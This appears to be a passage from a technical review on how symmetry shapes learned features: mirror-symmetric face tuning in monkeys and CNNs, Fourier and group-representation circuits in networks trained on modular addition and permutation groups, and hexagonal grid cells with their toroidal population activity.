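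In the network models, shift symmetry determines the family of waves, and higher-order statistics determine whether many of them combine into a local patch. The symmetry constrains the weights much more tightly in the Gaussian case. Any set of weights can be written as a sum of Fourier waves, so describing a local filter as a sum of waves adds little unless something limits which waves can occur. The experiments never remove the shift symmetry, so they do not show what such a network would learn without it.

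How far this extends to photographs is uncertain. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained on ordinary image classification do not develop convolutional structure unless researchers add pruning or special penalties, but Olah and colleagues report that such networks do learn Gabor filters. Photographs filtered the way the retina filters them also tend to have heavy-tailed pixel values, for which the kurtosis rule, taken literally, predicts waves. Lufkin and colleagues suggest using natural images to investigate the disagreement with ICA.

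The main feature missing from these results is oriented stripes. The networks of Lufkin and colleagues produced local fields selective for neither orientation nor phase. The two-dimensional images of Ingrosso and Goldt contain sharp edges in every direction, so edges in the data are evidently not enough to make a network learn Gabor functions. When Lufkin and colleagues first passed the images through a filter with a centre and an opposing surround, as the retina does, the fields developed separate regions of opposite sign, but this case is hard to analyse. They cite earlier work on efficient coding in which selectivity for orientation depended on noise in the neurons' inputs and responses.

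## Mirror-symmetric responses to faces

Besides edge and stripe detectors, which appear near the start of visual processing, brains and image networks share a feature that appears much later. In a part of the monkey brain that processes faces, some neurons respond strongly, and almost equally, to the left and right profiles of the same face, but weakly to its front view. Researchers call this mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning.

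### Recordings from the macaque face patches

Macaques have six small regions in the temporal lobe, called face patches, where most neurons distinguish faces from other objects. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao (2010) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to locate the patches in two monkeys and recorded from single neurons in four of the patches. Two of these, ML and MF, lie in the middle of the temporal lobe, and the other two, AL and AM, lie further forward. The monkeys saw pictures of 25 people, each from eight directions.

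Neurons in ML and MF that preferred profiles responded to the left or the right profile, but not both. In AL, 92 of 215 neurons responded at least twice as strongly to one full profile as to frontal faces, and on average they responded 92% as strongly to the other profile as to the first. Freiwald and Tsao tested 57 AL neurons further with computer-generated heads turned in many directions, and the responses of 43 peaked at two separate, mirror-symmetric positions. The responses of AM neurons depended much less on the direction of the head, and some AM neurons responded to only one or two people, from almost any angle.

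The average delay before a response was 88 milliseconds in ML and MF, 104 in AL and 124 in AM. Freiwald and Tsao conclude that signals probably pass through AL on their way to AM. They propose that AL neurons pool signals from neurons tuned to mirror-symmetric views, and that AM neurons then pool all views of a person. This wiring would produce the observed responses, but it doesn't explain why AL neurons combine the two profiles. When a head turns, a left profile is followed by a left half profile, so a neuron that linked successive views would combine those two first.

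### Even and odd templates

*View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning* (Leibo, Liao and colleagues, 2016) derives the tuning from the symmetry of the head. Let $x_\theta$ be the picture of a head turned by the angle $\theta$ from the front, and let $R$ flip a picture from left to right. If the two halves of the head are mirror images, then $Rx_\theta=x_{-\theta}$. Head turns do not form a group of transformations of the picture, because a frontal picture does not contain everything visible in profile, but $R$ and the identity do form a group.

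Suppose a neuron receives pictures of one head turning from one profile to the other, and learns by Oja's rule, which Poggio and colleagues also used to derive Gabor-like filters. Its weights $w$ converge to a principal component of the views, an eigenvector of their covariance matrix $C$. Every view occurs together with its mirror image, so $C$ commutes with $R$. By the same algebra as for shifts, $Rw$ is then an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue as $w$. When no other component has that eigenvalue, $Rw$ must be a multiple of $w$, and since flipping twice changes nothing, $Rw=w$ or $Rw=-w$. The template is therefore either even (unchanged by a flip) or odd (reversed in sign). It follows that

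$$w\cdot x_{-\theta}=(Rw)\cdot x_\theta=\pm\,w\cdot x_\theta,$$

and squaring the response removes the sign.

Three pixels are enough for an example. Let the left profile be $(3,1,0)$, the frontal view $(1,2,1)$ and the right profile $(0,1,3)$. Adding up the products of pixel values over the three views gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&5&1\\5&6&5\\1&5&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are the templates below. Subtracting the average picture first would change only the first eigenvalue, not the templates.

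| Template | Eigenvalue | Symmetry | Squared response to left profile, front, right profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1)$ | 16 | even | 16, 16, 16 |
| $(1,0,-1)$ | 9 | odd | 9, 0, 9 |
| $(1,-2,1)$ | 1 | even | 1, 4, 1 |

The second template gives a neuron that prefers profiles, and the third gives one that prefers frontal faces. Freiwald and Tsao found both types in AL. Without the square, the second template would respond to the two profiles with 3 and −3.

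The two-element group has only two harmonics, one that assigns 1 to the flip and one that assigns −1. They sort the templates into even and odd, but the pictures determine the templates' shape, so the feature has a group-theoretic explanation without any sinusoids. The symmetry also has a different origin from shift symmetry, because an image of almost any object can shift, but a profile has a mirror image among the object's other views only if the object is symmetric. In the journal version, *View-Tolerant Face Recognition and Hebbian Learning Imply Mirror-Symmetric Neural Tuning* (2017), Leibo and colleagues accordingly attribute the tuning to "group properties of the stimuli".

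They tested the model on 40 computer-generated heads, each in 39 views, using 20 heads as templates and the other 20 for testing. The model had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. Pooling over the components of each template head worked as well as pooling over its stored views when the model kept enough components, and it did better when the model kept all 39.

Other learning rules also lead to view tolerance after pooling, but not necessarily to mirror-symmetric tuning before it. In a simulation with ICA, the templates were neither even nor odd. ICA can mix principal components, and mixing an even template with an odd one destroys the symmetry. For example, $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ add up to $(2,1,0)$, whose squared responses to the three views are 49, 16 and 1. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AL may therefore learn by something like Oja's rule. This inference depends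 on the assumption that nothing else produces the tuning, but ordinary image classifiers produce it without Oja's rule.

### Equivariant features and pooling

Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, explain how. Let $f(x)$ be the map that one channel of a convolutional layer computes from the picture $x$. The channel is equivariant to reflection if flipping the picture flips the map, so that $f(Rx)=Rf(x)$. Convolution guarantees equivariance to shifts but not to flips. An edge detector that requires the bright side on the left, for instance, fails this condition. A channel that marks noses in profile, whichever way they point, satisfies it. If a later unit $h$ averages the map over all positions, then

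$$h(f(Rx))=h(Rf(x))=h(f(x)).$$

For a symmetric head, this unit responds equally to $x_\theta$ and $x_{-\theta}$. It can still respond more strongly to profiles than to frontal faces, because a frontal face doesn't show the nose in profile.

This condition is stricter than the equivariance of the feature families in InceptionV1, where flipping a picture of a dog's head moves the activity from one unit to another. Averaging each unit's map over positions would not combine the two units' responses.

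Farzmahdi and colleagues rendered 25 objects from each of nine categories in nine views, from left to right profile, and presented the images to AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each object and layer, they computed a matrix of dissimilarities between the responses to all pairs of views. They then correlated this matrix with a copy with its columns reversed, leaving out the frontal view. The correlation is high if a layer responds differently to different views but similarly to mirror-image views.

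For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, this index was below 0.1 in all the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onwards. Cars and boats had high values even in the first layer, because their fronts and backs look roughly the same, which makes even their side views nearly symmetric. Fruits and flowers, which have no clear plane of symmetry, had low values in every layer.

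Replacing the first fully connected layer with a plain average over positions gave nearly the same index, so the jump does not require specially learned weights in that layer. The layers before it do need to be trained. In the trained network, equivariance to left-right flips rose from one convolutional layer to the next and exceeded equivariance to up-down flips and 90-degree rotations. In an untrained network, equivariance to left-right flips fell in the deeper layers, and the index stayed about the same from layer to layer.

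Further tests on AlexNet showed that the tuning relies on local details. Units kept it when the researchers showed only the most important parts of a picture, and largely kept it when those parts were shuffled. They lost it when the researchers greyed out those parts.

The index also peaked at a fully connected or averaging layer in the other convolutional networks tested, including ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. The vision transformer had also learned to classify ImageNet photographs but did not show this pattern, so the architecture matters as well as the task.

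### Changing the labels

Farzmahdi and colleagues trained four networks with the same design to find out which aspects of training matter, and tested all of them on the rendered objects.

| Training images | Labels | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 categories | considerable |
| Photographed house numbers | 10 digits | very low |
| House numbers, half of them flipped | flipped digits keep their label | considerable |
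| House numbers, half of them flipped | flipped digits get 10 new labels | low |

The last two networks trained on the same images, so their data were equally symmetric and only the reward for ignoring flips differed. This is close to the experiment needed to test the causal claim, and the result supports learner invariance as the cause. The effect carried over from digits to faces, although none of the four training sets contained faces.

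The comparison has two small flaws. The network with 20 labels had more categories to learn, and some of its labels were nearly impossible to get right because a flipped 0 or 8 looks much like the original. These flaws probably do not explain the result, because the network trained on ordinary house numbers had neither and also showed little tuning.

Oja's rule does not use labels, so it would learn the same templates from both sets of flipped digits. Leibo and colleagues' account thus relies on data symmetry, while Farzmahdi and colleagues' account relies on learner invariance. Either or both could apply to monkeys, since they see symmetric objects turn and also need to recognize them from both sides.

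### Comparison with the monkey data

Farzmahdi and colleagues used similarity matrices to compare their networks with Freiwald and Tsao's recordings. ML and MF matched AlexNet's last convolutional layers best, AL matched the first fully connected layer, and AM matched the fully connected layers in general. The researchers then split each layer's activity into a part that stays the same when the picture is flipped and a part that changes sign. The unchanging part accounted for nearly all of the match with both AL and AM, so the match is evidence of flip tolerance, but not specifically of AL's combination of flip tolerance and view tuning.

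VGGFace, a network trained to identify people, had one of the lowest indices. Its responses differed more between two people seen from the same angle than between two views of one person, while the reverse was true of a similar network trained on ImageNet. Training on faces is therefore not necessary for mirror-symmetric tuning and does not reliably produce it.

The journal *eLife* published the paper with its reviews. In assessing the first version, the editors called the study valuable and found convincing evidence that learning expands mirror-symmetric tuning. They also objected that some interpretations lacked explicit support and that the paper overlooked mirror symmetry before training. One reviewer cited earlier work by Baek and colleagues, who had found mirror-symmetric units in untrained networks, and argued that learning only amplifies tuning that random weights already produce.

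Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed that such units exist, but found that their earlier criterion had also accepted many units with asymmetric tuning. With a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units in a trained network as in an untrained one. The reviewer's description is thus partly right for single units, but the mirror symmetry of the layer as a whole depends on training. In response to the reviews, Farzmahdi and colleagues also added the comparison with recordings and most of the architectures, and the final evaluation no longer contained the two objections. They agreed with another reviewer that mirror-symmetric tuning is a possible but not necessary step towards view invariance, since some models go directly from single views to full invariance.

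### Predictions and recent tests

| | Leibo and colleagues | Farzmahdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that produce the effect | symmetric kinds that the system has seen turning | symmetric objects of any kind, even unfamiliar ones |
| Training required | exposure to the views, without labels | a task that treats mirror images alike |
| Stage | squared templates, just before the final pooling | the first pooling over the whole image |
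| Position of the object | centred in the image | anywhere in the image |

In the recordings, AL neurons tolerate changes of position fairly well, which favours the pooling account over the Hebbian one. A more elaborate Hebbian model might explain this tolerance by learning templates at many positions.

An older explanation for the effect is anatomical. The brain's hemispheres are mirror images, and connections between them link corresponding neurons, so a picture and its left-right flipped copy activate linked neurons. This could also explain why people and other animals confuse b with d more often than b with p. The networks produce the effect without hemispheres, so such wiring is not necessary. In brains, the wiring could still contribute by giving neurons receptive fields that cover both halves of the view.

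*View-symmetric representations of faces in human and artificial neural networks* (Zhu, Watson and colleagues, 2025) tested VGGFace on other head movements. View symmetry emerged in the fully connected layers when heads turned left or right, but not when they nodded up or down or tilted towards a shoulder. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it emerges when opposite rotations produce mirror images. This fits the result for nodding but not for tilting, because tilting a symmetric frontal face by 45 degrees to either side also produces mirror images. Perhaps the network learned to ignore flips only for upright faces. Its designers had also added flipped copies of the training photographs, which directly rewards ignoring flips.

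The fully connected layers also agreed with people's similarity ratings and with fMRI responses in higher visual areas. It is less certain whether humans have a counterpart of AL. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) cites one study that found mirror-symmetric coding in a human face area, and others that attribute such findings to simple properties of the images.

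Farzmahdi and colleagues predict the same tuning for objects other than faces, in regions at the same stage as AL. Raman, Bognár and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for bodies in *Keypoint-based modeling reveals fine-grained body pose tuning in superior temporal sulcus neurons*. They showed two macaques 720 pictures of a computer-generated monkey in 45 poses, each from 16 views, and recorded from a middle and an anterior region that respond to bodies. On average, a model with mirror-symmetric view tuning fitted responses better than models tuned to single views in the anterior region, but not in the middle region. The effect therefore appears at the later stage, as it does in the face patches.

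Both accounts predict this result, because monkeys constantly see other monkeys turn. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to record responses to kinds of symmetric objects the monkeys have never seen. The Hebbian account predicts no mirror-symmetric tuning for such objects, while the pooling account predicts it immediately.

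## Networks trained on modular addition and other group operations

Photographs and turning heads have only approximate symmetries, so it is hard to say exactly what a theory of symmetry predicts for them. Modular addition has exact symmetries, and the researcher chooses the group. Adding two numbers modulo $p$ means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by $p$. Months work this way with $p=12$. Four months after October (10) is February (2), because $10+4=14$, which leaves a remainder of 2. The numbers from 0 to $p-1$ can be arranged in a circle, and adding $a$ moves every number $a$ places around it.

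Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 is next to 5. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

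### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It first turns the numbers $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of $w_ka$ and $w_kb$, where $w_k=2\pi k/p$, for a few frequencies $k$. This places each number on a circle. The middle layers then combine the two angles, using the identity

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score, which is a weighted sum over the frequencies of

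$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. For $p=5$, $a=3$ and $b=4$, the correct answer is 2, and the scores are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| $k=2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but for $p=113$ the best wrong answer would then score 0.998 and the correct answer 1, so a tiny error could change the result. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, but they all give the correct answer the highest score. The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

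### Evidence from weights and ablations

The first layer's weights were appreciably large at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers used five of these. The weights leading from the hidden units to the scores were almost entirely combinations of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A quadratic formula in the waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 hidden units. Five cosines of the predicted form explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

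Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation to test whether the network uses the waves, since a good fit does not prove that it does. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten wave directions from the hidden activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

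The waves developed well before test accuracy rose. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network gradually built the Fourier mechanism while still relying on memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network did not generalize in this way. This suggests that favoring small weights helped select the waves.

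Other architectures learn waves too. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) describes the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, and confirms that accuracy depends on the waves by intervening on the weights. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier research found that simple networks with one hidden layer use all the frequencies, that transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit.

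### The invariance of the task

The network's output must change if one shifts a single input, but the correct answer stays the same if one adds $g$ to $a$ and subtracts $g$ from $b$. Modulo 5, for example, $(3,4)$ and $(0,2)$ both add up to 2.

The invariance theorem of Marchetti and colleagues can accommodate this symmetry, because they extend it to inputs that consist of several copies of the group. Here the group shifts the first copy forwards and the second backwards. A complex unit that satisfies the theorem must have weights proportional to $e^{iwa}$ for the first number and $e^{-iwb}$ for the second. If both constants are 1, its squared magnitude is

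$$\left|e^{iwa}+e^{-iwb}\right|^2=2+2\cos(w(a+b)).$$

Invariance thus leads directly to the quantity that the transformer computes in its middle layers.

However, the theorem assumes that the output is invariant for every possible input vector and that the function determines the weights up to a phase. Training on modular addition covers only the $p^2$ pairs of numbers, and a network can get all of them right without using waves. It could have one hidden unit for each pair $(a_0,b_0)$, which receives 1 if $a=a_0$, another 1 if $b=b_0$, and a constant $-1$. After a ReLU, only the unit for the current pair is active, and it can give the correct answer a score of 1. This lookup table has the required invariance on the pairs, but none of its weights follow a harmonic. It needs 25 units for $p=5$ and 12,769 for $p=113$, far more than the transformer's 512. The limited size of the network may therefore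 matter as much as the invariance in explaining why it learns waves.

### Groups whose elements do not commute

If the structure of the group determines the features, training the same kind of network on a different group should produce that group's harmonics. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested this on seven groups, including $S_5$ (the 120 permutations of five objects), the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and two groups of shifts. The networks had to predict the product $ab$ of two elements $a$ and $b$.

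Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks replace rotations of a circle with matrices. For an irreducible representation $\rho$, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each answer $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which occurs at $c=ab$. With the $2\times2$ block for the symmetries of the triangle, the correct answer scores 2, two wrong answers score −1 and the remaining three score 0. For a group of shifts, the trace of the $2\times2$ rotation matrix is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so modular addition is a special case.

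They examined one network for $S_5$ in detail. Of its 128 hidden units, seven used the sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Another 119 used the standard representation, which consists of $4\times4$ matrices. The remaining two units were never active. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Removing the part of the hidden activity that corresponded to the standard representation of $ab$ increased the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

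The similar results for all seven groups are the best evidence so far that a task's group structure causes Fourier features. When the group changed and the network design and training method stayed much the same, the networks learned the harmonics of the new group. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of invariance, because changing the group also changes the whole table of correct answers.

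The networks drew on the same set of possible features, but did not all learn the same ones. In 50 training runs on $S_5$ that differed only in their random seed, the sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most runs learned two representations, but some learned more. They usually learned the sign representation first, but did not always learn the others in order of dimension. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the results support weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but not strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

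### The coset explanation

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on $S_5$ and on the permutations of six objects, and concluded that it uses a different algorithm. Their explanation relies on subgroups, subsets of a group that are themselves groups, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that leave object 1 in place. Combining each of these with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5.

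Suppose that the network must combine two permutations, first $\tau$ and then $\sigma$. The product moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when $\sigma$ moves to place 5 whatever $\tau$ has put object 1 in. A hidden unit can check this by adding two numbers. One depends on the place that $\sigma$ moves to 5, and the other on the place to which $\tau$ moves object 1:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
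| Weight for $\sigma$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Weight for $\tau$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero if the two places are the same. If the sum is positive, the unit activates, which means that the product does not move object 1 to place 5. A second unit with opposite signs activates when the sum is negative. Similar units for all 25 combinations of object and place can identify the whole permutation.

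Stander and colleagues searched every subgroup for the one whose cosets best matched each hidden unit. In 128 networks for $S_5$ and 100 for the larger group, cosets helped explain more than 99% of the units, and most units were almost constant within each coset. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single unit detect both positive and negative sums. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, even though the networks had not been trained with this function.

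They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They think the scores correlate with traces because the networks in effect count the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share.

The coset explanation cannot replace the Fourier account of addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the group of shifts has only two subgroups, the identity alone and the whole group, and their cosets give a network nothing useful to detect. For $S_5$, which has 156 subgroups, the coset explanation is a serious alternative.

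### Testing the explanations with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups of researchers had described the individual units correctly but had missed how the units work together. In their account, a network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices $\rho(g)$ only permute. For the triangle, these could be the three vectors from its centre to its corners. If $b$ and $b'$ are two vectors from the set and $a$ is a fixed direction, a hidden unit has the weights

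$$b^\top\rho(x)\,a,\qquad -a^\top\rho(y)\,b',\qquad -b^\top\rho(z)\,b'$$

for the first input $x$, the second input $y$ and the answer $z$. All three are combinations of the entries of one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The weight for $y$ depends only on where $\rho(y)$ moves $b'$. In the triangle it can take at most three values, one for each corner, and it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed.

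This also explains a preference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned the standard representation of $S_5$ much more often than its product with the sign representation, which has the same dimension. The standard representation permutes a set of five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 units, one for each pair. The other representation needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 units.

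To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that reads a network's weights and guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. A more complete explanation should give a higher guarantee or a faster program. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. The program based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. The one based on sets of vectors guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and took on average a third as long as trying every input.

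However, the new explanation also gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, and many of these did deviate from the proposed circuit. A failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the program may greatly overestimate the errors. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit. The interventions had effects in the same direction there, so the success with the absolute value is weaker evidence for cosets than it first appears.

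In the circuit Wu and colleagues describe, the scores depend only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is $c-a-b$ for modular addition. The networks that fit this description have learned the task's invariance approximately, although their architecture does not enforce it.

### Large margins favour single frequencies

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why training finds harmonics when other solutions exist. They consider a network with one hidden layer and squared activations. For the inputs $a$ and $b$, each unit contributes

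$$(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_c$$

to the score of $c$. Even with this restricted form, some networks answer every pair correctly without concentrating their units on single frequencies.

Their explanation is based on the margin, the smallest amount by which the correct answer beats the best wrong answer on any input. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin, so margins are only comparable between networks with weights of the same overall size. If training includes a very small penalty on large weights, the network with the lowest penalized loss has close to the largest possible margin for weights of that size.

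For modular addition, a unit's average contribution to the margin, with all wrong answers counted equally, is proportional to

$$\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j),$$

where the hats denote Fourier coefficients. The product of three coefficients rewards concentration. If a unit divides its power equally between two frequencies, every coefficient shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and every product by $2\sqrt2$. The two products then add up to only 71% of what one frequency would have achieved. The best unit therefore uses one frequency in all three sets of weights, and the phases of $u$ and $v$ add up to the phase of $w$.

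Morwani and colleagues prove that every network with the largest margin consists of such units and uses every frequency. The proof assumes squared activations, all $p^2$ pairs in the training data and at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units. It also defines the size of the network as the sum of the cubes of the lengths of the units' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay uses the sum of their squares. In a similar theorem for certain groups with real representations, including $S_5$, each unit uses one irreducible representation. Both theorems describe the networks with the largest margin but not how training reaches them.

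In a network trained under these conditions, almost all of each unit's power was at a single frequency. With a ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the typical share was about 90%. The theory is less successful at predicting which features a network learns. It predicts all 56 frequencies for addition modulo 113, but the transformer used five. For $S_5$ it predicts all six nontrivial representations, but most networks learned two. But these networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. For $S_5$, those include having at least 1,190 hidden units, more than nine times as many as Chughtai and colleagues' network had.

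### Following the weights during training

Another approach is to calculate how the weights change. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues let each group element enter the network as a transformed copy of one fixed vector. A network with one hidden layer then learns the irreducible representations in an order that depends on the vector's power in each. They assume vanishingly small initial weights, complete data, a squared-error loss and a polynomial activation function whose degree equals the sequence length. They class earlier work by Tian (2024), like that of Morwani and colleagues, as an explanation based on gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions.

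The order is less clear when each number has its own symbol, as in modular addition, because this code has equal power at every frequency. In the theory, the features are also distinct from how a network uses them. To multiply $k$ elements, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of $2^k$ units. A recurrent network can multiply them one after another in $k$ steps, and a deeper network can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel in about $\log k$ layers.

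*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* treats products of two elements and does not need vanishing initial weights. Each unit starts with random weights of fixed length. The activation is again the square, and training uses the complete multiplication table. While the scores are small, training changes the weights in a way that increases an energy. For groups of shifts, this energy is the same sum of three-way products that appears in Morwani and colleagues' margin, so the largest margin and early training favour single frequencies for the same mathematical reason.

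For any finite group, the proof also describes the coefficients that remain once a unit's weights contain only one nontrivial representation (and its complex conjugate, if different). For a four-dimensional representation, each set of weights has a $4\times4$ matrix of coefficients. Training reduces this matrix to rank one, meaning it is a column times a row. The matrices also align across layers, so the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. For shifts, the matrices are single numbers, and alignment means that the input phases sum to the output phase.

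The units that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks already have this form. Their coefficient matrices are $ab^\top$ for the first input, $-b'a^\top$ for the second and $-b'b^\top$ for the answer. Multiplying the input matrices gives

$$(-b'a^\top)(ab^\top)=-\|a\|^2\,b'b^\top,$$

which is a positive multiple of the answer's matrix. The agreement is encouraging because the proof does not cover ReLUs. But the proof does not require $b$ and $b'$ to come from a small set of vectors, so it does not explain why the weights are constant on cosets.

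The proof also suggests why different runs learn different features. For commutative groups, if the phases are already aligned, the frequency with the largest initial coefficient comes to dominate, and its advantage grows exponentially. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each unit learns. In non-commutative groups, larger representations tend to start with more weight, and they dominate more often in the paper's simulations of wide networks. By contrast, the $S_5$ networks of Chughtai and colleagues never learned the largest representation. Those networks had few units and were trained with weight decay, which may have favoured representations that need fewer units.

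The argument is still incomplete. The main theorem uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate only while the scores are small, and the bound on the error holds for a limited time. A second stage of training freezes the directions of the weights and lets only their scale grow. The paper proves that the resulting network answers every pair correctly, but only for commutative groups in which no harmonic except the constant one is real. The proof uses the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs, so it does not explain grokking.

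In the commutative case, the paper also gives both inputs the same weights and calculates the scores of a very wide network. Apart from a constant, the scores are proportional to 2 for the correct answer $a+b$, plus 1 for $2a$ and 1 for $2b$. With $p=5$, $a=3$ and $b=4$, the correct answer 2 scores 2, and the answers 1 and 3 each score 1. With inputs 0 and 2, the correct answer is still 2, but the answers that score 1 are 0 and 4. So the scores are not invariant, even though the network always chooses the correct answer and every unit has the weights of a single harmonic.

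## Grid cells and networks trained to navigate

An animal walking in the dark can estimate where it is by adding up its movements, an ability called path integration. As in modular addition, the steps add together and their order does not matter. Part of the mammalian brain appears to perform path integration with periodic patterns, much as Nanda and colleagues' transformer adds numbers with waves.

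The medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, contains neurons called grid cells. Each grid cell fires when the animal is near any point of a lattice of equilateral triangles that covers the floor. Researchers call this pattern hexagonal because each point's six nearest neighbours form a hexagon. They have found grid cells in mice, rats and bats. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, instead fire at one or a few seemingly random locations.

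Grid cells are grouped into modules, and cells in the same module fire on lattices that have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. A rat has several modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next. Conjunctive cells also fire on a lattice, but only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the attempts to explain this arrangement and treats the link to path integration as well established. For example, removing a type of glutamate receptor from this part of the mouse brain disrupted the grid cells but not other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) is more cautious about this link,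 because it is hard to separate grid cells cleanly from the rest of the region.

### Three waves and a torus

The usual model of a grid cell, which *Hexagons all the way down* also adopts, is a sum of three plane waves:

$$g(x)=\cos(k_1\cdot(x-c))+\cos(k_2\cdot(x-c))+\cos(k_3\cdot(x-c)).$$

Here $x$ is the animal's position and $c$ is one of the points where the cell fires most. The vectors $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ have equal length and point 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero, and the stripes of the three waves cross at 60 degrees. At $c$ all three cosines are 1, so the sum is 3. The sum is 3 again wherever the first two waves have completed whole cycles from $c$, because the third must then have as well. These points form a hexagonal lattice whose spacing is $2/\sqrt3$, or about 1.15, times the wavelength. The lowest value of the sum is $-1.5$, so adding 1.5 keeps it from being negative,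 which a firing rate cannot be.

This pattern fills the whole room, whereas a Gabor function is confined to a window. Grid cells are therefore closer than simple cells to the harmonics of the shift group, although each grid cell combines three harmonics.

All cells in a module have the same lattice, so if the animal moves by one lattice step, every cell fires as it did before. The module's activity therefore depends only on the animal's position within a single rhombus-shaped tile. Leaving the tile through one edge is the same as entering it through the opposite edge, so joining opposite edges gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The phases of two of the waves serve as coordinates on the torus.

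In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) looked for this torus in recordings of 7,671 units from three rats. They identified six modules with 66 to 189 grid cells each. At every moment, a module's firing rates define a point in a space with one dimension per cell. Gardner and colleagues reduced this space to its first six principal components. An ideal module made of three waves also varies along six directions, a cosine and a sine for each wave.

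They then applied persistent cohomology, a method that detects holes in a cloud of points. It places a ball around every point, enlarges all the balls together, and records when each hole appears and closes. Holes that last over a wide range of radii probably reflect the true shape of the cloud. A torus has four features: one connected piece, two separate loops that cannot shrink to a point, and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features while the rats foraged in an open box, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

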